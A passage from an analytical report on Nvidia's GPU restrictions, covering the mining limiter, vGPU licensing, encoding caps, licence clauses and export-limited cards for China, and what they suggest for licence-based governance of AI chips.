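The timing makes a connection between the LAPSUS$ leak and the bypasses plausible. NBMiner had gained only five percentage points between August and November 2021 and then had no full bypass until May 2022, about ten weeks after LAPSUS$ said it had leaked the limiter's source code. Two competing teams succeeded within a day of each other. Like the bypass that LAPSUS$ had offered to developers of mining software, theirs worked on version 2 of the limiter but not version 3. TweakTown's *NVIDIA LHR crypto mining gimp has been unlocked, for Linux at least* called the timing suspicious and raised the possibility that the teams were talking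 to each other or that Nvidia had helped them, but it had no evidence for either.

There are more ordinary explanations. NBMiner's developers recommended particular recent Nvidia drivers for the full bypass, so both teams may have found the same weakness in a new release. One team may also have learned from the other's program. NiceHash didn't reveal its method. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* presumed that NiceHash wanted to stop Nvidia from fixing the weakness, while KitGuru thought NiceHash was more worried about other developers copying the method. An honest developer could have either motive, so NiceHash's secrecy isn't evidence that it used stolen code.

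### How long each version held

| Version | On sale | First large failure | Time until then | Ethereum speed denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late February 2021 | Driver 470.05, mid-March 2021 | Under three weeks | About half, then none on a suitable single-card PC |
| 2 | Mid-May to June 2021 | NBMiner, 15 August 2021 | About eleven weeks for most cards | About 45%, then 33%, 28% from November, and none from May 2022 |
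| 3 | January 2022 | NBMiner or NiceHash, May 2022 | About four months | About half, then 10% |

The percentages for version 2 come from 2Miners' tests of the RTX 3080 Ti, which went on sale in early June 2021. Someone who mined only Ethereum and installed each new release of NBMiner the day it came out would have lost 45% of full speed to the limiter for 73 days, 33% for 101 days and 28% for 164 days. That averages about 33% over the eleven months before the full bypass. Including the months from then until Ethereum stopped using miners lowers the average to about 24%.

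## Virtual GPU licensing and its licence servers

Nvidia's virtual GPU (vGPU) software requires a licence for almost any work a machine does with it, so it mostly doesn't have to identify what a card is doing before slowing it, as the mining limiter did. The machine requests a licence from a licence server when it starts, and it usually runs slower if it doesn't get one. Of Nvidia's commercial limits, this is the most like the operating licences that CNAS proposed.

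### Sharing one GPU among many machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer running as a program on a real one. A company can run dozens of them on a server in its data centre and let employees use them over the network as their office PCs. The software that runs the virtual machines on the server is called a hypervisor. According to NVIDIA's documentation for release 20, vGPU software gives several virtual machines direct access to one physical GPU at the same time. An administrator could, for example, divide a card with 48 GB of memory into 24 virtual GPUs of 2 GB each for office workers, or give all 48 GB to one engineer.

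The buyers are mostly organisations that host desktops or applications for their staff. NVIDIA's *vGPU FAQ* mentions software ranging from office programs and web browsers to engineering design, oil exploration and medical imaging. Cloud companies also offer vGPU. Microsoft Azure and Alibaba Cloud include the licence with the service, while IBM and Oracle customers have to bring their own.

Nvidia supports its virtual GPU software on a list of data-centre and workstation cards that includes no GeForce models. According to Nvidia, customers can buy licences and then download the special drivers from its Licensing Portal, or register for a free 90-day trial.

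### Editions and prices

Nvidia sells three editions of its virtual GPU software, priced per "concurrent user". A company with 500 employees, of whom at most 300 use virtual desktops at once, needs 300 licences. A desktop counts as long as it is running, even if its user has disconnected. The table gives the suggested prices from Nvidia's packaging and pricing guide, but resellers set the final prices.

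| Edition | Intended use | Subscription, per year | Perpetual licence | Cheapest five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Applications (vApps) | Individual programs, or desktops that share one server system | $10 | $20, plus $5 a year for support | $45 |
| Virtual PC (vPC) | Office desktops | $50 | $100, plus $25 a year | $200 |
| RTX Virtual Workstation (vWS) | Professional graphics, AI development | $250 | $450, plus $100 a year | $900 |

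The last column is a calculation. Buyers of a perpetual licence must also pay for five years of support, so a vWS licence costs $450 + 5 × $100 = $950 over that time. Five separate annual subscriptions would cost $1,250. A single five-year subscription would cost $900, assuming the $180 in Nvidia's price list is the price per year.

Nvidia segments the market here too, but through software. The same physical card can run desktops under vPC at $50 or under vWS at $250. vWS adds CUDA and raises the maximum screen resolution from 5K to 8K, among other features. Schools and universities pay $50 a year for vWS, the same as a business pays for vPC, so Nvidia also charges different customers different prices for the same product.

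There used to be a fourth edition, Virtual Compute Server, for jobs that need a GPU's arithmetic rather than its graphics. Nvidia's documentation for release 13 still included it. Nvidia has since moved it into AI Enterprise, its package of software for running AI in businesses, although a sample status report from Nvidia still shows the old product name, along with the licence's expiry time to the second. Nvidia licenses AI Enterprise per GPU, by subscription or permanently, according to the *NVIDIA Enterprise Licensing Guide* (Newsom, 2026). A server with eight GPUs would therefore need eight licences, however many people used it. This is closer to what a government would want to count, since export controls apply to chips rather than to individual users.

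### One licence cycle

Before a machine can borrow a licence, the customer has to set up a licence server. This can be a Cloud License Service, which Nvidia hosts on its portal, or a Delegated License Service, which the customer runs in its own data centre. The customer assigns some of its licences to the server, then creates a file called a client configuration token and copies it to the virtual machines.

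The token doesn't give a machine permission to run. It contains the address of the licence server and a digital signature that lets the driver check that nobody has altered it. Its default life is 12 years, according to NVIDIA, so the short-lived part of the system is the licence that the machine borrows. The guide for release 20 by NVIDIA, together with the company's other licensing pages, describes roughly this cycle:

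1. The virtual machine starts and its vGPU runs at full capability. The Nvidia driver inside the machine, known as the guest driver, reads the token and checks its signature.
2. The driver contacts the licence server over an encrypted connection and asks for the edition that matches its type of vGPU.
3. If the server has a suitable licence free, it lends it to the machine and removes it from the available pool.
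4. The machine renews the licence while it keeps running.
5. When the machine shuts down, it returns the licence, and another machine can borrow it.

An administrator can instead tie the licence to a person's session, so that the machine borrows it at login and returns it at logout.

Luk (2021) gives the default lease length as 1,440 minutes, or one day, and says that an administrator can set it anywhere from 10 to 10,080 minutes. But according to an NVIDIA (2025) support page for release 19, if a machine isn't shut down cleanly, its licence stays checked out for seven days, which matches the 10,080-minute maximum rather than the one-day default. One day seems the more likely default because Luk describes the setting itself, though Nvidia may have changed it since 2021.

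The length of the lease matters to customers whose machines often crash or disappear. Suppose a company with 300 licences runs automated tests that create 100 virtual machines a day and destroy them without a proper shutdown. It would run out of licences after three days with seven-day leases, whereas one-day leases would keep only about 100 licences unavailable at any time. NVIDIA recommends shortening the lease for this reason.

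The server also denies a licence to any machine whose clock differs from its own by more than 10 minutes, according to NVIDIA's *NLS client fails to acquire a license*. The rule is meant to stop people from winding a clock back, presumably to make an expired licence look valid, but it also blocks honest customers whose clocks didn't adjust correctly for daylight saving time.

NVIDIA's *Licensing Issues* lists other ways a paying customer can end up without a licence. A firewall may block the connection, or the customer may have bought vPC but set up a type of vGPU that requires vWS. In one case, a machine borrows a licence on the last day of a subscription and then can't renew it, even though the customer has already bought the next subscription. Nvidia advises borrowing the licence at least a day earlier. An operating licence for AI chips would probably fail in similar ways, and a failure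 could stop work much more expensive than running an office desktop.

### When the server is out of reach

If a machine starts while the licence server is unreachable, it runs at full speed for 20 minutes before the penalties begin. A machine that already has a licence can presumably keep it until the lease expires, so a one-day lease may give the administrator several hours to repair the connection. NVIDIA correctly says that the software "runs with or without a valid license server connection", but it may run very slowly without one.

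Customers that can't risk this can keep spare servers. NVIDIA supports clusters of up to nine local servers, in which one lends the licences while the others keep copies of its records and can take over.

A local server needs no connection to Nvidia. The customer downloads a file of licences from the portal and uploads it to the server. Since release 15, Nvidia has also offered "node-locked" licences for machines that can't reach even a local server. These licences are files stored on the machine itself.

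Starting with version 3.4 of the licence system, the files for local servers expire three years after the customer downloads them. Nvidia calls this a "Security Policy Enhancement" but doesn't say what prompted it. Customers with a "perpetual" licence and a local server apparently now have to return to the portal every three years. Machines with release 18 or later of the vGPU software can't get licences from an older server, so customers who want new drivers have to upgrade the server and download a fresh file. Nvidia had used the same kind of pressure with the GeForce licence and the mining limiter.

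The choice of server therefore determines how quickly Nvidia could cut off a customer. If the company stopped lending licences from its own cloud, machines that relied on it would lose their licences when the current lease ran out, which would take at most about a day by Luk's figure. A customer that had just downloaded a file for its local server could continue for almost three years. A regulator would face the same trade-off with operating licences, because long licences make chips easier to run in isolated data centres but also keep stolen or smuggled chips working for longer.

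### What an unlicensed machine loses

Nvidia increases the penalty in two stages. The exact figures below come from NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for release 16:

| Time since the machine started | Frame rate | CUDA programs | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 minutes | Not capped | Full speed | None |
| After 20 minutes | At most 15 frames per second | Slowed | None listed |
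| After 24 hours | At most 3 frames per second | Stop working | Less access to GPU resources, so some programs fail or show errors |

The guide for release 20 has the same two deadlines but says only that performance is degraded and then degraded further. Nvidia had reached release 21.1 by early November 2026, according to its documentation index. The specific limits may well be unchanged, since release 13 had the same ones and *About GRID Licensing Reference*, the help page for Nvidia's control panel, also gives 3 frames per second and no CUDA. It adds that the restrictions disappear once the machine gets a licence.

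At 15 frames per second, video and scrolling look jerky but someone can still work. At 3, even moving a mouse pointer becomes difficult. For an AI program that displays nothing, the penalty that matters is the loss of CUDA. A training run of several days would slow down after 20 minutes and fail on the second day. Nvidia doesn't publish how much it slows CUDA in the first stage.

When the product was called GRID, an early version of the penalties limited an unlicensed vGPU to 1280×1024 pixels and 3 frames per second as soon as it started, according to NVIDIA's *GRID Licensing User Guide*. The current penalties don't include a lower screen resolution, and resolution limits now depend on the edition a customer has licensed.

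Nvidia seems to have been much more lenient in between. According to its undated *GRID Licensing Guide*, an unlicensed vGPU ran at full capability and Windows users only saw a warning. This guide is probably the later of the two, because it covers the Tesla M10, a card that the other doesn't list among the licensed models. If so, Nvidia went from an immediate penalty to none, and then settled on one with a 20-minute delay. It didn't explain these changes, but they show that it could adjust the penalty in software without replacing any cards.

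### The guest driver and the contract

Most of the technical enforcement seems to be in the guest driver, which finds the server and obtains the licence. The timetable for penalties starts when the machine boots and loads this driver. The host software divides the physical card into virtual GPUs of particular types, and the type determines which licence edition the driver requests.

Nvidia's licensing guides don't mention the card's firmware checking the licence, and a newer chip can be in virtual GPU mode whether or not anyone has paid for a licence. The customer's administrator controls the virtual machine, its clock and its network connection, and may also run the licence server.

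Nvidia relies on the licence agreement alone, with no technical check, when a company runs ordinary PC programs under a vApps licence and either gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine or runs the vGPU software without a hypervisor. If the company uses the same setups for professional 3D graphics, it needs a vWS licence, which the software checks.

Even where the software checks for a vApps licence, it may check only a small share of the licences the customer needs. A vApps server can let many people share one virtual machine, and each of them needs a licence, but the driver checks only one licence per machine. If 600 people use 20 virtual machines, 30 to a machine, the contract requires 600 licences, which cost $6,000 a year in total. The software checks for only 20 of them, which cost $200. Nvidia therefore depends on the customer's honesty for the other $5,800, about 97% of the total.

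Nvidia's command-line tool also reports a product as licensed when its use depends only on the contract, even if the machine hasn't borrowed a licence. An inspector therefore couldn't rely on that status as proof of permission. Attestation for governance would need the chip to sign a statement that a valid licence was present, and to do so for every use the rule was meant to control.

### Unsupported cards and imitation servers

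In 2021 an independent software project made vGPU work on some consumer cards on which Nvidia didn't support it. Software can't add circuits, so those cards must already have had the hardware to be shared among virtual machines. Nvidia had blocked the feature in software, whereas it has disabled some other parts of its chips in the silicon itself.

People have also written imitation licence servers, which answer a machine's request in place of Nvidia's. Users can therefore defeat the licence check without changing the GPU. It isn't known how many people use these servers, or whether many are businesses that would otherwise have paid.

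Neither kind of workaround necessarily costs Nvidia much. A hobbyist who shares one gaming card between two virtual machines at home would probably not have bought a data-centre card and a set of licences. In terms of the damaged-goods example, the people who get around the restriction are mostly buyers who would have paid little for the full product. Nvidia would have a much stronger reason to block these tools if large companies began to use them.

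### Why companies mostly pay

Businesses have good reasons to buy licences even though the technical barrier is modest. One is that the fee is small compared with the work that depends on it. A virtual workstation licence costs $250 a year, or about a dollar per working day. A company with 300 office desktops would save at most $15,000 a year by avoiding vPC licences, and its staff would then depend on software that Nvidia wouldn't help to repair.

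A vGPU subscription includes new versions, support for new hardware, security patches and direct access to Nvidia's engineers. The patches matter especially here because the software sits between virtual machines that are meant to be isolated from one another. Nvidia maintains a long-term version for up to three years, so a company that got hold of a copy and stopped paying would eventually be running unpatched software on its main servers. It also couldn't easily report a fault without drawing attention to its missing licences.

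Audits are another risk. Software companies commonly check whether their business customers have bought enough licences, and Nvidia's general driver licence of February 2025 requires customers to answer reasonable requests for information. The vGPU licence server records how many licences a company uses. A customer may count its users another way, but Nvidia says the method must be reliable. An audit could compare these figures with the number of employees who have virtual desktops, and a large gap would be hard to explain.

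A vGPU customer also faces more legal risk than someone with an old GeForce driver did. It has usually bought the software under a business agreement, and Nvidia knows its name and address. A customer that deliberately bypassed the licence check would struggle to argue that it had misunderstood a vague word like "datacenter". Nvidia could claim breach of contract and perhaps copyright infringement, as it apparently did against Sakura, and an employee who knew about the bypass could report it.

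These pressures work on companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia and can't easily hide. They would have less effect on a smuggler, who gets no official support and has already broken the law. So although most large businesses presumably comply, that is only weak evidence that the same licence check would stop someone determined to evade it.

### Beside an operating licence

Under both kinds of licence, permission expires and performance falls without it. But a vGPU licence covers software, so someone who doesn't want to share a GPU can often do without the licence. A company could install an ordinary compute driver from NVIDIA's public download pages on the same data-centre card and train a neural network at full speed without vGPU. An operating licence would have to apply to the chip itself, whichever driver its owner chose. The second column of the table is based on the general proposal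 from CNAS, with Petrie's offline design as one way to do without a network.

| | vGPU licence | Governance operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Nvidia, through its own cloud or a server the customer runs | The manufacturer or a regulator |
| Subject | A concurrent user or virtual machine; a GPU under AI Enterprise | An individual chip |
| Expiry | A lease of about a day, within a subscription or a perpetual licence; three years for a local server's file | A fixed period, after which the chip needs a new key |
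| Offline use | Yes, with a local server or a file on the machine | Possible if the owner can load a signed licence by hand |
| Penalty | Reduced speed after 20 minutes, and no CUDA after 24 hours (release 16 figures) | The chip slows or stops |
| Place of enforcement | Mainly the guest driver, and for some uses only the contract | Firmware and security hardware on the chip |

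## Which restrictions Nvidia dropped and which it kept

Nvidia earns money from vGPU licences every year, so it has a reason to keep the checks that enforce them. Of its other restrictions, it removed the mining limiter after about 20 months but has kept the data-centre clause for more than eight years. One explanation is that Nvidia loosens a limit once it stops helping sales. If so, a limit that serves only public policy would be at risk from the start unless a law required it.

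### The end of the mining limiter

On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched from mining to proof of stake, in which chosen validators confirm transactions without racing to compute hashes. According to *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* (Shilov, 2022), about a month later Nvidia released Windows driver 522.25 and Linux driver 520.56.06, which no longer slowed mining.

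Nvidia didn't mention the change in its release notes. A Reddit user called Timbers007 noticed it when an RTX 3080 Ti reached 112 MH/s, which had previously required a bypass, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). In PC Gamer's test on Ethereum Classic, the same model ran at 75 MH/s with a driver from before the change and 103 MH/s with one from after it. Owners only had to install the new driver. An Nvidia driver could therefore switch off the limit on the later cards too, as driver 470.05 had done on the original RTX 3060.

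People disagreed about the motive. TechPowerUp called the removal a "last-ditch effort to clear inventory" of RTX 30 cards, but doubted that it would raise sales because miners were selling their used cards for much less. PC Gamer replied that selling old stock to miners made little sense when mining had barely paid for much of the year. It estimated that a card drawing 300 watts would need about 600 MH/s on Ethereum Classic to get close to breaking even, about six times what the unlocked RTX 3080 Ti achieved.

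The timing also counts against the stock-clearing theory. Miners had been able to bypass the limiter completely on most cards since May, so lifting it in October gave them little new. If Nvidia had wanted to sell old cards to miners, it would have done better to lift the limit before September, while Ethereum mining still earned something, and announce it.

PC Gamer thought Nvidia was just removing "surplus code". A reader of Shilov's article suggested that the limiter might have slowed other programs by mistake, so removing it also removed a possible source of complaints. This explanation is more convincing, although Nvidia never confirmed it. Other readers thought the limiter's real purpose was to push miners towards Nvidia's mining-only cards, a purpose that would also have disappeared with Ethereum mining.

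### GeForce cards in virtual machines

GPU passthrough gives one virtual machine a whole graphics card, whereas vGPU software divides a card among several. Passthrough is useful to Linux users who want to play Windows games in a virtual machine. Nvidia's GeForce driver used to check whether it was running in a virtual machine, and hobbyists got past the check by configuring the machine to hide that it was virtual. In *NVIDIA has enabled GPU passthrough beta support for a Windows virtual machine*, a message to a mailing list for passthrough users, Kővágó (2021) shows that his own settings included a fake vendor name.

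Nvidia dropped its check for virtual machines in driver 465.89, released on 30 March 2021. Nvidia described passthrough as a beta feature for Windows 10, but Kővágó found that it also worked on Windows 8.1 with a GTX 980. When someone on the list asked how this differed from what they already did, Kozicki (2021), in *NVIDIA has enabled GPU passthrough beta support for a Windows virtual machine*, replied that Nvidia had now committed to the feature and that users no longer had to hide the virtual machine.

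Nvidia said GPU passthrough would help Linux users who play Windows games and developers who test games on both systems, according to the announcement reproduced in Casas's *NVIDIA Officially Enables GPU Passthrough On GeForce Graphics Cards*. These uses explain why some customers wanted the feature, but not why Nvidia had blocked it or changed its mind in 2021. The most likely reason for the block is that Nvidia wanted companies to buy professional cards for their virtual machines.

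Nvidia kept most of that protection. A GeForce card can serve only one virtual machine at a time, and Nvidia told anyone who wanted to share a card, in its announcement, to buy a Tesla, Quadro or RTX enterprise GPU. The computer also needs a second GPU for its own use. The driver no longer stopped cloud companies from renting out GeForce cards, one to each customer, but the GeForce licence already prohibited commercial hosting, which was the most valuable business use.

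No obvious change in the market explains the timing. Nvidia was also tightening the mining limiter that spring, so it was not loosening its restrictions on GeForce cards in general.

### A rising cap on video encoding

Since the Kepler generation, Nvidia's GPUs have included a separate circuit, called NVENC, for compressing video. A gamer can use it to broadcast a game without slowing it down, and a streaming company can use it to convert many videos at once. Nvidia limits how many videos GeForce cards can compress at once but sets no limit on many professional cards.

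Nvidia has raised the GeForce cap on concurrent encoding sessions at least four times. TechPowerUp reported an increase from two to three. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Lifts Some Video Encoding Limitations from Consumer GPUs* reported that the cap rose to five in March 2023. It had reached eight by September 2024, when arche (2024) asked other users to confirm the new figure in *NVIDIA GeForce GPUs now support up to 8 concurrent encoding sessions*. In December 2025, Kayo33 (2025) noted in *Number of NVENC sessions* that Nvidia's website now gave a limit of 12.

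The current limit of 12 sessions applies to the whole computer, according to Nvidia's *NVENC Application Note*. A gamer with one card can use all 12, but a company that puts eight GeForce cards in a server gets only 1.5 sessions per card. Nvidia's speed figures suggest that a single user will rarely reach the limit. One encoder on a recent GeForce card can compress 977 frames of high-definition video a second at its fastest setting, enough for 16 streams at 60 frames per second. At the slowest high-quality setting, it can compress 227 frames a second, enough for three streams. Nvidia has therefore made the limit much less annoying for ordinary customers while keeping it useful against large video services.

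Nvidia also kept a hardware limit. According to Tom's Hardware, the chip in the RTX 4090 has three encoders, but Nvidia enabled only two on the gaming card, while workstation and data-centre cards with the same chip use all three. The third encoder stayed disabled on the RTX 4090 when Nvidia raised the session limit.

Nvidia raised the cap to five without an announcement. Users had been removing it for years by patching the driver, which breaks the licence but apparently took little skill. One reader of the Tom's Hardware article said the patch changed a single file, and another said it had to be reapplied after every driver update. The first reader, who had an RTX 3060 in a home media server, believed the card could convert ten videos at once, which would mean that even the new limit halved its capacity.

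Readers suggested other reasons. One thought that Windows' own recording feature might use one session while popular streaming software needed two more, so cards Nvidia sold for "game streaming" would struggle to do it. Another pointed to Intel's cheaper graphics cards, which had no such cap. Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses.

### The Titan Xp and AMD's new cards

In August 2017 Nvidia released a driver that made its Titan Xp card much faster in professional design programs. The Titan Xp cost $1,200. Its workstation counterpart, the Quadro P6000, had the same number of cores and twice the memory, but cost $5,000.

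Williams (2017), in *Quick Gage*, tested the Titan Xp with the old and new drivers. Its score in a test based on Siemens NX, a program for designing machine parts, rose more than sevenfold, from 9.99 to 72.53. Its scores rose 70% in SolidWorks and 100% in Creo, two similar programs. In the animation program Maya, which Nvidia had named in its announcement, one test ran 2.8 times as fast and another became 21% slower. Two other programs showed no real change.

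Nvidia presented the new driver as a set of optimisations and promised "3x more performance in applications like Maya". KitGuru's *Nvidia launches driver update to boost Titan Xp performance in professional apps* concluded that Nvidia had deliberately held the card back to protect Quadro sales. A sevenfold gain from one driver release is easier to explain if Nvidia already had the faster code in its Quadro driver, though real optimisation can also produce large gains. Nvidia also limited the improvement to the Titan Xp. Williams installed the same driver on a GTX 1060 and found no gain.

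Nvidia released the driver that unlocked certain professional features on the Titan Xp within days of AMD's launch of new professional cards. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Unlocks Certain Professional Features for TITAN Xp Through Driver Update* (2017) called the release an attempt to pre-empt sales of AMD's cards. This counts against the idea that Nvidia loosens only limits that no longer help it, since slower design software on the Titan still gave people a reason to pay for a Quadro.

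The prices may explain why Nvidia accepted the loss. A customer who chose a Titan Xp over a P6000 reduced Nvidia's revenue by $3,800, while one who chose it over an AMD card added $1,200. Ignoring production costs, the new driver would break even if it won slightly more than three customers from AMD for each one it took from Quadro. The P6000's remaining lead in the design programs also limited the loss, as it was nearly twice as fast in SolidWorks.

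But less than four months later, Nvidia added the data-centre ban to the licence for the same Titan cards.

### Limits around the data-centre business

Nvidia has kept the data-centre clause and the vGPU licences even though people evade both. The restrictions protect sales to data centres, which now bring in most of Nvidia's revenue. NVIDIA (2026) still makes the right to use its enterprise software conditional on "payment of applicable fees".

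The 2025 driver licence supports the view that the GeForce terms exist to separate the product lines. Nvidia generally allows customers to run its driver on machines they own or lease. For GeForce and Titan software, it allows only cards the customer owns and excludes data centres. Leasing a machine doesn't make a card less reliable, so Nvidia's stated worry about hot, crowded racks can't explain the ownership rule.

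### Double precision on GeForce cards

GeForce cards are still slow at double-precision arithmetic. In *How the AI Boom is Changing Nvidia's 15-Year FP64 Segmentation Strategy*, fp64enjoyer argues that the 64-to-1 ratio between single- and double-precision speed "is not a technology limitation" and that Nvidia has been widening the gap on consumer cards for 15 years. Nvidia could put more double-precision units in a gaming chip, but they would take up space and games don't need them.

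AI reduced the commercial value of this limit, since neural networks don't need double precision. Nvidia still kept the limit on GeForce cards, which suggests that it doesn't drop limits whenever they lose their value. It has also cut back double precision on its data-centre chips. The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision* warns that many customers who move from Hopper to Blackwell will pay more and get less double-precision speed. One of Nvidia's mathematics libraries now includes software that imitates double precision on lower-precision units.

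Nvidia probably kept the limit on GeForce cards' double-precision speed because removing it would cost money. Nvidia only had to change a driver to end the mining limiter, but faster double precision would need extra circuits in every new GeForce chip, and most gamers wouldn't benefit from them. The limit began as a way to protect sales of more expensive cards, and is now partly a way to save space on the chip. It may still protect some sales to scientists, so its survival has no single clear cause.

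### The ban on translating CUDA programs

Nvidia has also added a restriction that concerns competitors' chips. A developer with the source code of a CUDA program can adapt and recompile it for an AMD or Intel GPU. Someone with only the compiled program needs a translation layer, which converts the program's instructions to run on another company's chip. ZLUDA is the best-known example.

Nvidia's CUDA licence of 2 November 2020 allowed developers to use its tools only for programs intended for Nvidia GPUs, but it had no rule against translating those programs to run on other platforms (NVIDIA, 2020). NVIDIA's *End User License Agreement* (2021), last updated on 8 October 2021, contains a new clause that forbids people to take apart programs made with the CUDA tools "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026) still contains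 the same words.

Few people seem to have noticed the clause until March 2024, when a software engineer found it in the files that come with CUDA. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* (2024) identified the likely targets as ZLUDA and Chinese GPU makers such as Denglin and Moore Threads, which advertise some compatibility with CUDA. It left open whether Nvidia was responding to these projects or trying to prevent future ones. Recompiling from source remained legal, and AMD and Intel both supply tools that help.

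It isn't clear how much the clause prevents. One reader of the article pointed out that the wording applies to the person who does the reverse engineering, and may not cover someone who simply runs a translator made by others. Another asked whether Germany and other countries allow reverse engineering for compatibility regardless of a licence. Tom's Hardware reported that ZLUDA was struggling in 2024 because AMD and Intel had stopped backing it, so its troubles aren't evidence that the clause worked.

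The clause still has an obvious commercial purpose. Much AI software depends on CUDA, which gives its users a reason to keep buying Nvidia's chips. That reason would weaken if the same software ran well on a cheaper chip without any work by its developers.

### Comparing the cases

The purposes in the table are inferences from how each restriction worked, except where Nvidia stated one.

| Restriction | Likely purpose | Change in the market | What Nvidia did | Nvidia's public explanation |
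|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining limiter | Leave cards for gamers and sell miners other cards | Ethereum mining ended in September 2022 | Removed it in October 2022 | None for the removal |
| Block on GeForce in virtual machines | Protect professional cards | None obvious | Allowed one virtual machine per card from March 2021 | Useful for Linux gamers and game developers |
| Cap on video encoding | Protect professional cards | Intel sold cards without a cap | Raised it from 2 to 12 by December 2025 | None known |
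| Slow design software on the Titan Xp | Protect Quadro cards | AMD launched rival cards | Released much of the speed in August 2017 | Better performance for creative work |
| Data-centre clause | Protect data-centre cards | AI demand grew enormously | Kept it and removed the mining exception | GeForce cards aren't designed for data centres |
| Slow double precision on GeForce | Protect professional cards | AI needed less precision | Kept it | None known |
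| vGPU licences | Charge for sharing a GPU | Data centres became Nvidia's main business | Kept them, with changes to the penalties | Nvidia sells them as a product |
| CUDA translation clause | Keep CUDA users on Nvidia chips | Rival chips improved | Added it by October 2021 and kept it | None known |

The mining limiter is the best evidence that Nvidia drops limits when they lose their commercial purpose. Nvidia seems to drop permissions for the same reason, since the mining exception to the data-centre clause was gone from the driver licence within months of the end of Ethereum mining.

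But Nvidia also keeps limits that bring it no obvious revenue. It still withholds the signed firmware that Nouveau needs for the GTX 900 and GTX 10 cards, even though its own free driver runs them at full speed. Perhaps preparing the firmware would take work and too few customers care. If so, a limit can outlast its purpose because lifting it takes effort.

Failed enforcement only partly explains which restrictions Nvidia loosened. Users had already found ways around the mining limiter, the virtual-machine check and the encoding cap when Nvidia loosened them, but they had also found ways around the vGPU licence and the data-centre clause, which Nvidia kept. Nvidia may lose less by giving up a limit once a workaround exists, because the users who care most have already escaped it. But a workaround doesn't seem to be enough for Nvidia to abandon a limit that large customers still obey.

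Competition can lead Nvidia to drop a restriction or to keep one. It probably led Nvidia to unlock more of the Titan Xp's speed, since customers who found the card too slow could now buy from AMD. But the CUDA clause makes it harder for customers to leave, so better rival chips give Nvidia more reason to keep the clause.

Nvidia may have ended the mining limiter partly to avoid maintaining and testing it in each new driver. Saving work can't explain the encoding changes, because a cap of 12 needs a check in the driver just as a cap of two does. Official support for passthrough probably created more work for Nvidia. Contract clauses take almost no work to keep in place, which may be one reason they last.

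Together, the cases suggest that Nvidia weighs the sales it would lose by loosening a limit against the customers it would please or win. It usually adjusts a limit instead of abolishing it. Allowing passthrough and raising the encoding cap helped people at home, while companies that wanted to share a GPU or run a large video service still needed professional cards. But eight well-known cases are too few to establish a rule, and almost any surviving limit can be explained by some possible benefit to sales.

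Nvidia removed the mining limiter and raised the encoding cap to five without announcing either change. The public learned of the limiter's removal because one owner happened to measure a card's speed. A government that relied on a limit in Nvidia's driver would therefore have to test every new release or require Nvidia to get approval before signing it.

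## Performance limits on gaming cards made for China

Nvidia chose the restrictions described so far and could loosen them when it liked. Since 2022, however, the US government has restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China on national security grounds, and Nvidia has responded by designing slower products for the Chinese market, including three gaming cards. The limits on these cards serve a public purpose, but they are much simpler than the mining limiter or a vGPU licence.

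### The 4,800 threshold

The main measure in the US export controls is "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A gaming card that scores 4,800 or more falls under the controls, so Nvidia can't freely sell it in China.

The number of bits matters because AI programs can use numbers of different lengths. Halving the length makes the numbers less precise, but typically lets a chip process twice as many of them per second. Multiplying the operations per second by the length cancels out this gain in speed. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 1,200 trillion 4-bit ones, scores 4,800 either way.

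Nvidia advertises the speed of its gaming cards in "AI TOPS", or trillions of AI operations per second. For the RTX 5090 and its Chinese version, the RTX 5090 D, this figure counts 4-bit operations. It also assumes that half the numbers in the AI model are zeros, arranged so that the chip can skip them, which doubles the advertised speed. The threshold applies to the speed without this shortcut, so the advertised figure has to be halved first:

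- RTX 5090: 3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6,704
- RTX 5090 D: 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750

3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* gives the Chinese card a score of 4,750, just below the limit of 4,800. Nvidia reduced the advertised AI speed by 29%, only slightly more than the 28.4% needed to bring the card down to the limit.

### Slower links, then fewer cores

Nvidia's first products for China under these controls were data-centre chips, the A800 and H800. The original October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded both a computing threshold and a limit on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia therefore kept the chips' AI computing performance and slowed their links, from 600 to 400 GB/s on the A800 and from 900 to 400 GB/s on the H800. Large models are trained on many chips that constantly exchange results, so slower links can slow training,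 but they don't affect jobs that fit on one chip. Nvidia doesn't seem to have explained whether it set the lower speed in silicon, with fuses or in firmware.

In October 2023 the US government dropped the link-speed test, which brought both chips under the controls. The new rule also covered the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's fastest gaming card, which was about 10% over the threshold.

Nvidia replaced the RTX 4090 in China with the RTX 4090 D, which cost 12,999 yuan ($1,842) and was 5% slower in games and creative work, according to CoinGeek. A company spokesperson said that Nvidia had "extensively engaged with the U.S. government" while developing it. The limit was in the silicon itself, which had 14,592 working cores instead of 16,384. That is 10.9% fewer, which would lower a score of about 5,280 to about 4,700.

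Disabling cores didn't cap the card's performance, though, because performance also depends on clock speed. Owners could raise the 4090 D's power limit to 600 watts and overclock it to recover the lost performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters*. By the same arithmetic, a 2% faster clock would have put the card over the threshold, and a 12% faster clock would have made up for all the missing cores.

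### The same chip with less AI speed

Nvidia used a different method for the RTX 5090 D, which came out in January 2025. The card has the same listed core count (21,760), clock speeds and memory (32 GB) as the ordinary RTX 5090, and Nvidia said that games would run just as well. Only its listed AI performance is lower. Unlike the cheaper version in the damaged-goods example, the card cost slightly more than the ordinary one when its Chinese price was converted into dollars.

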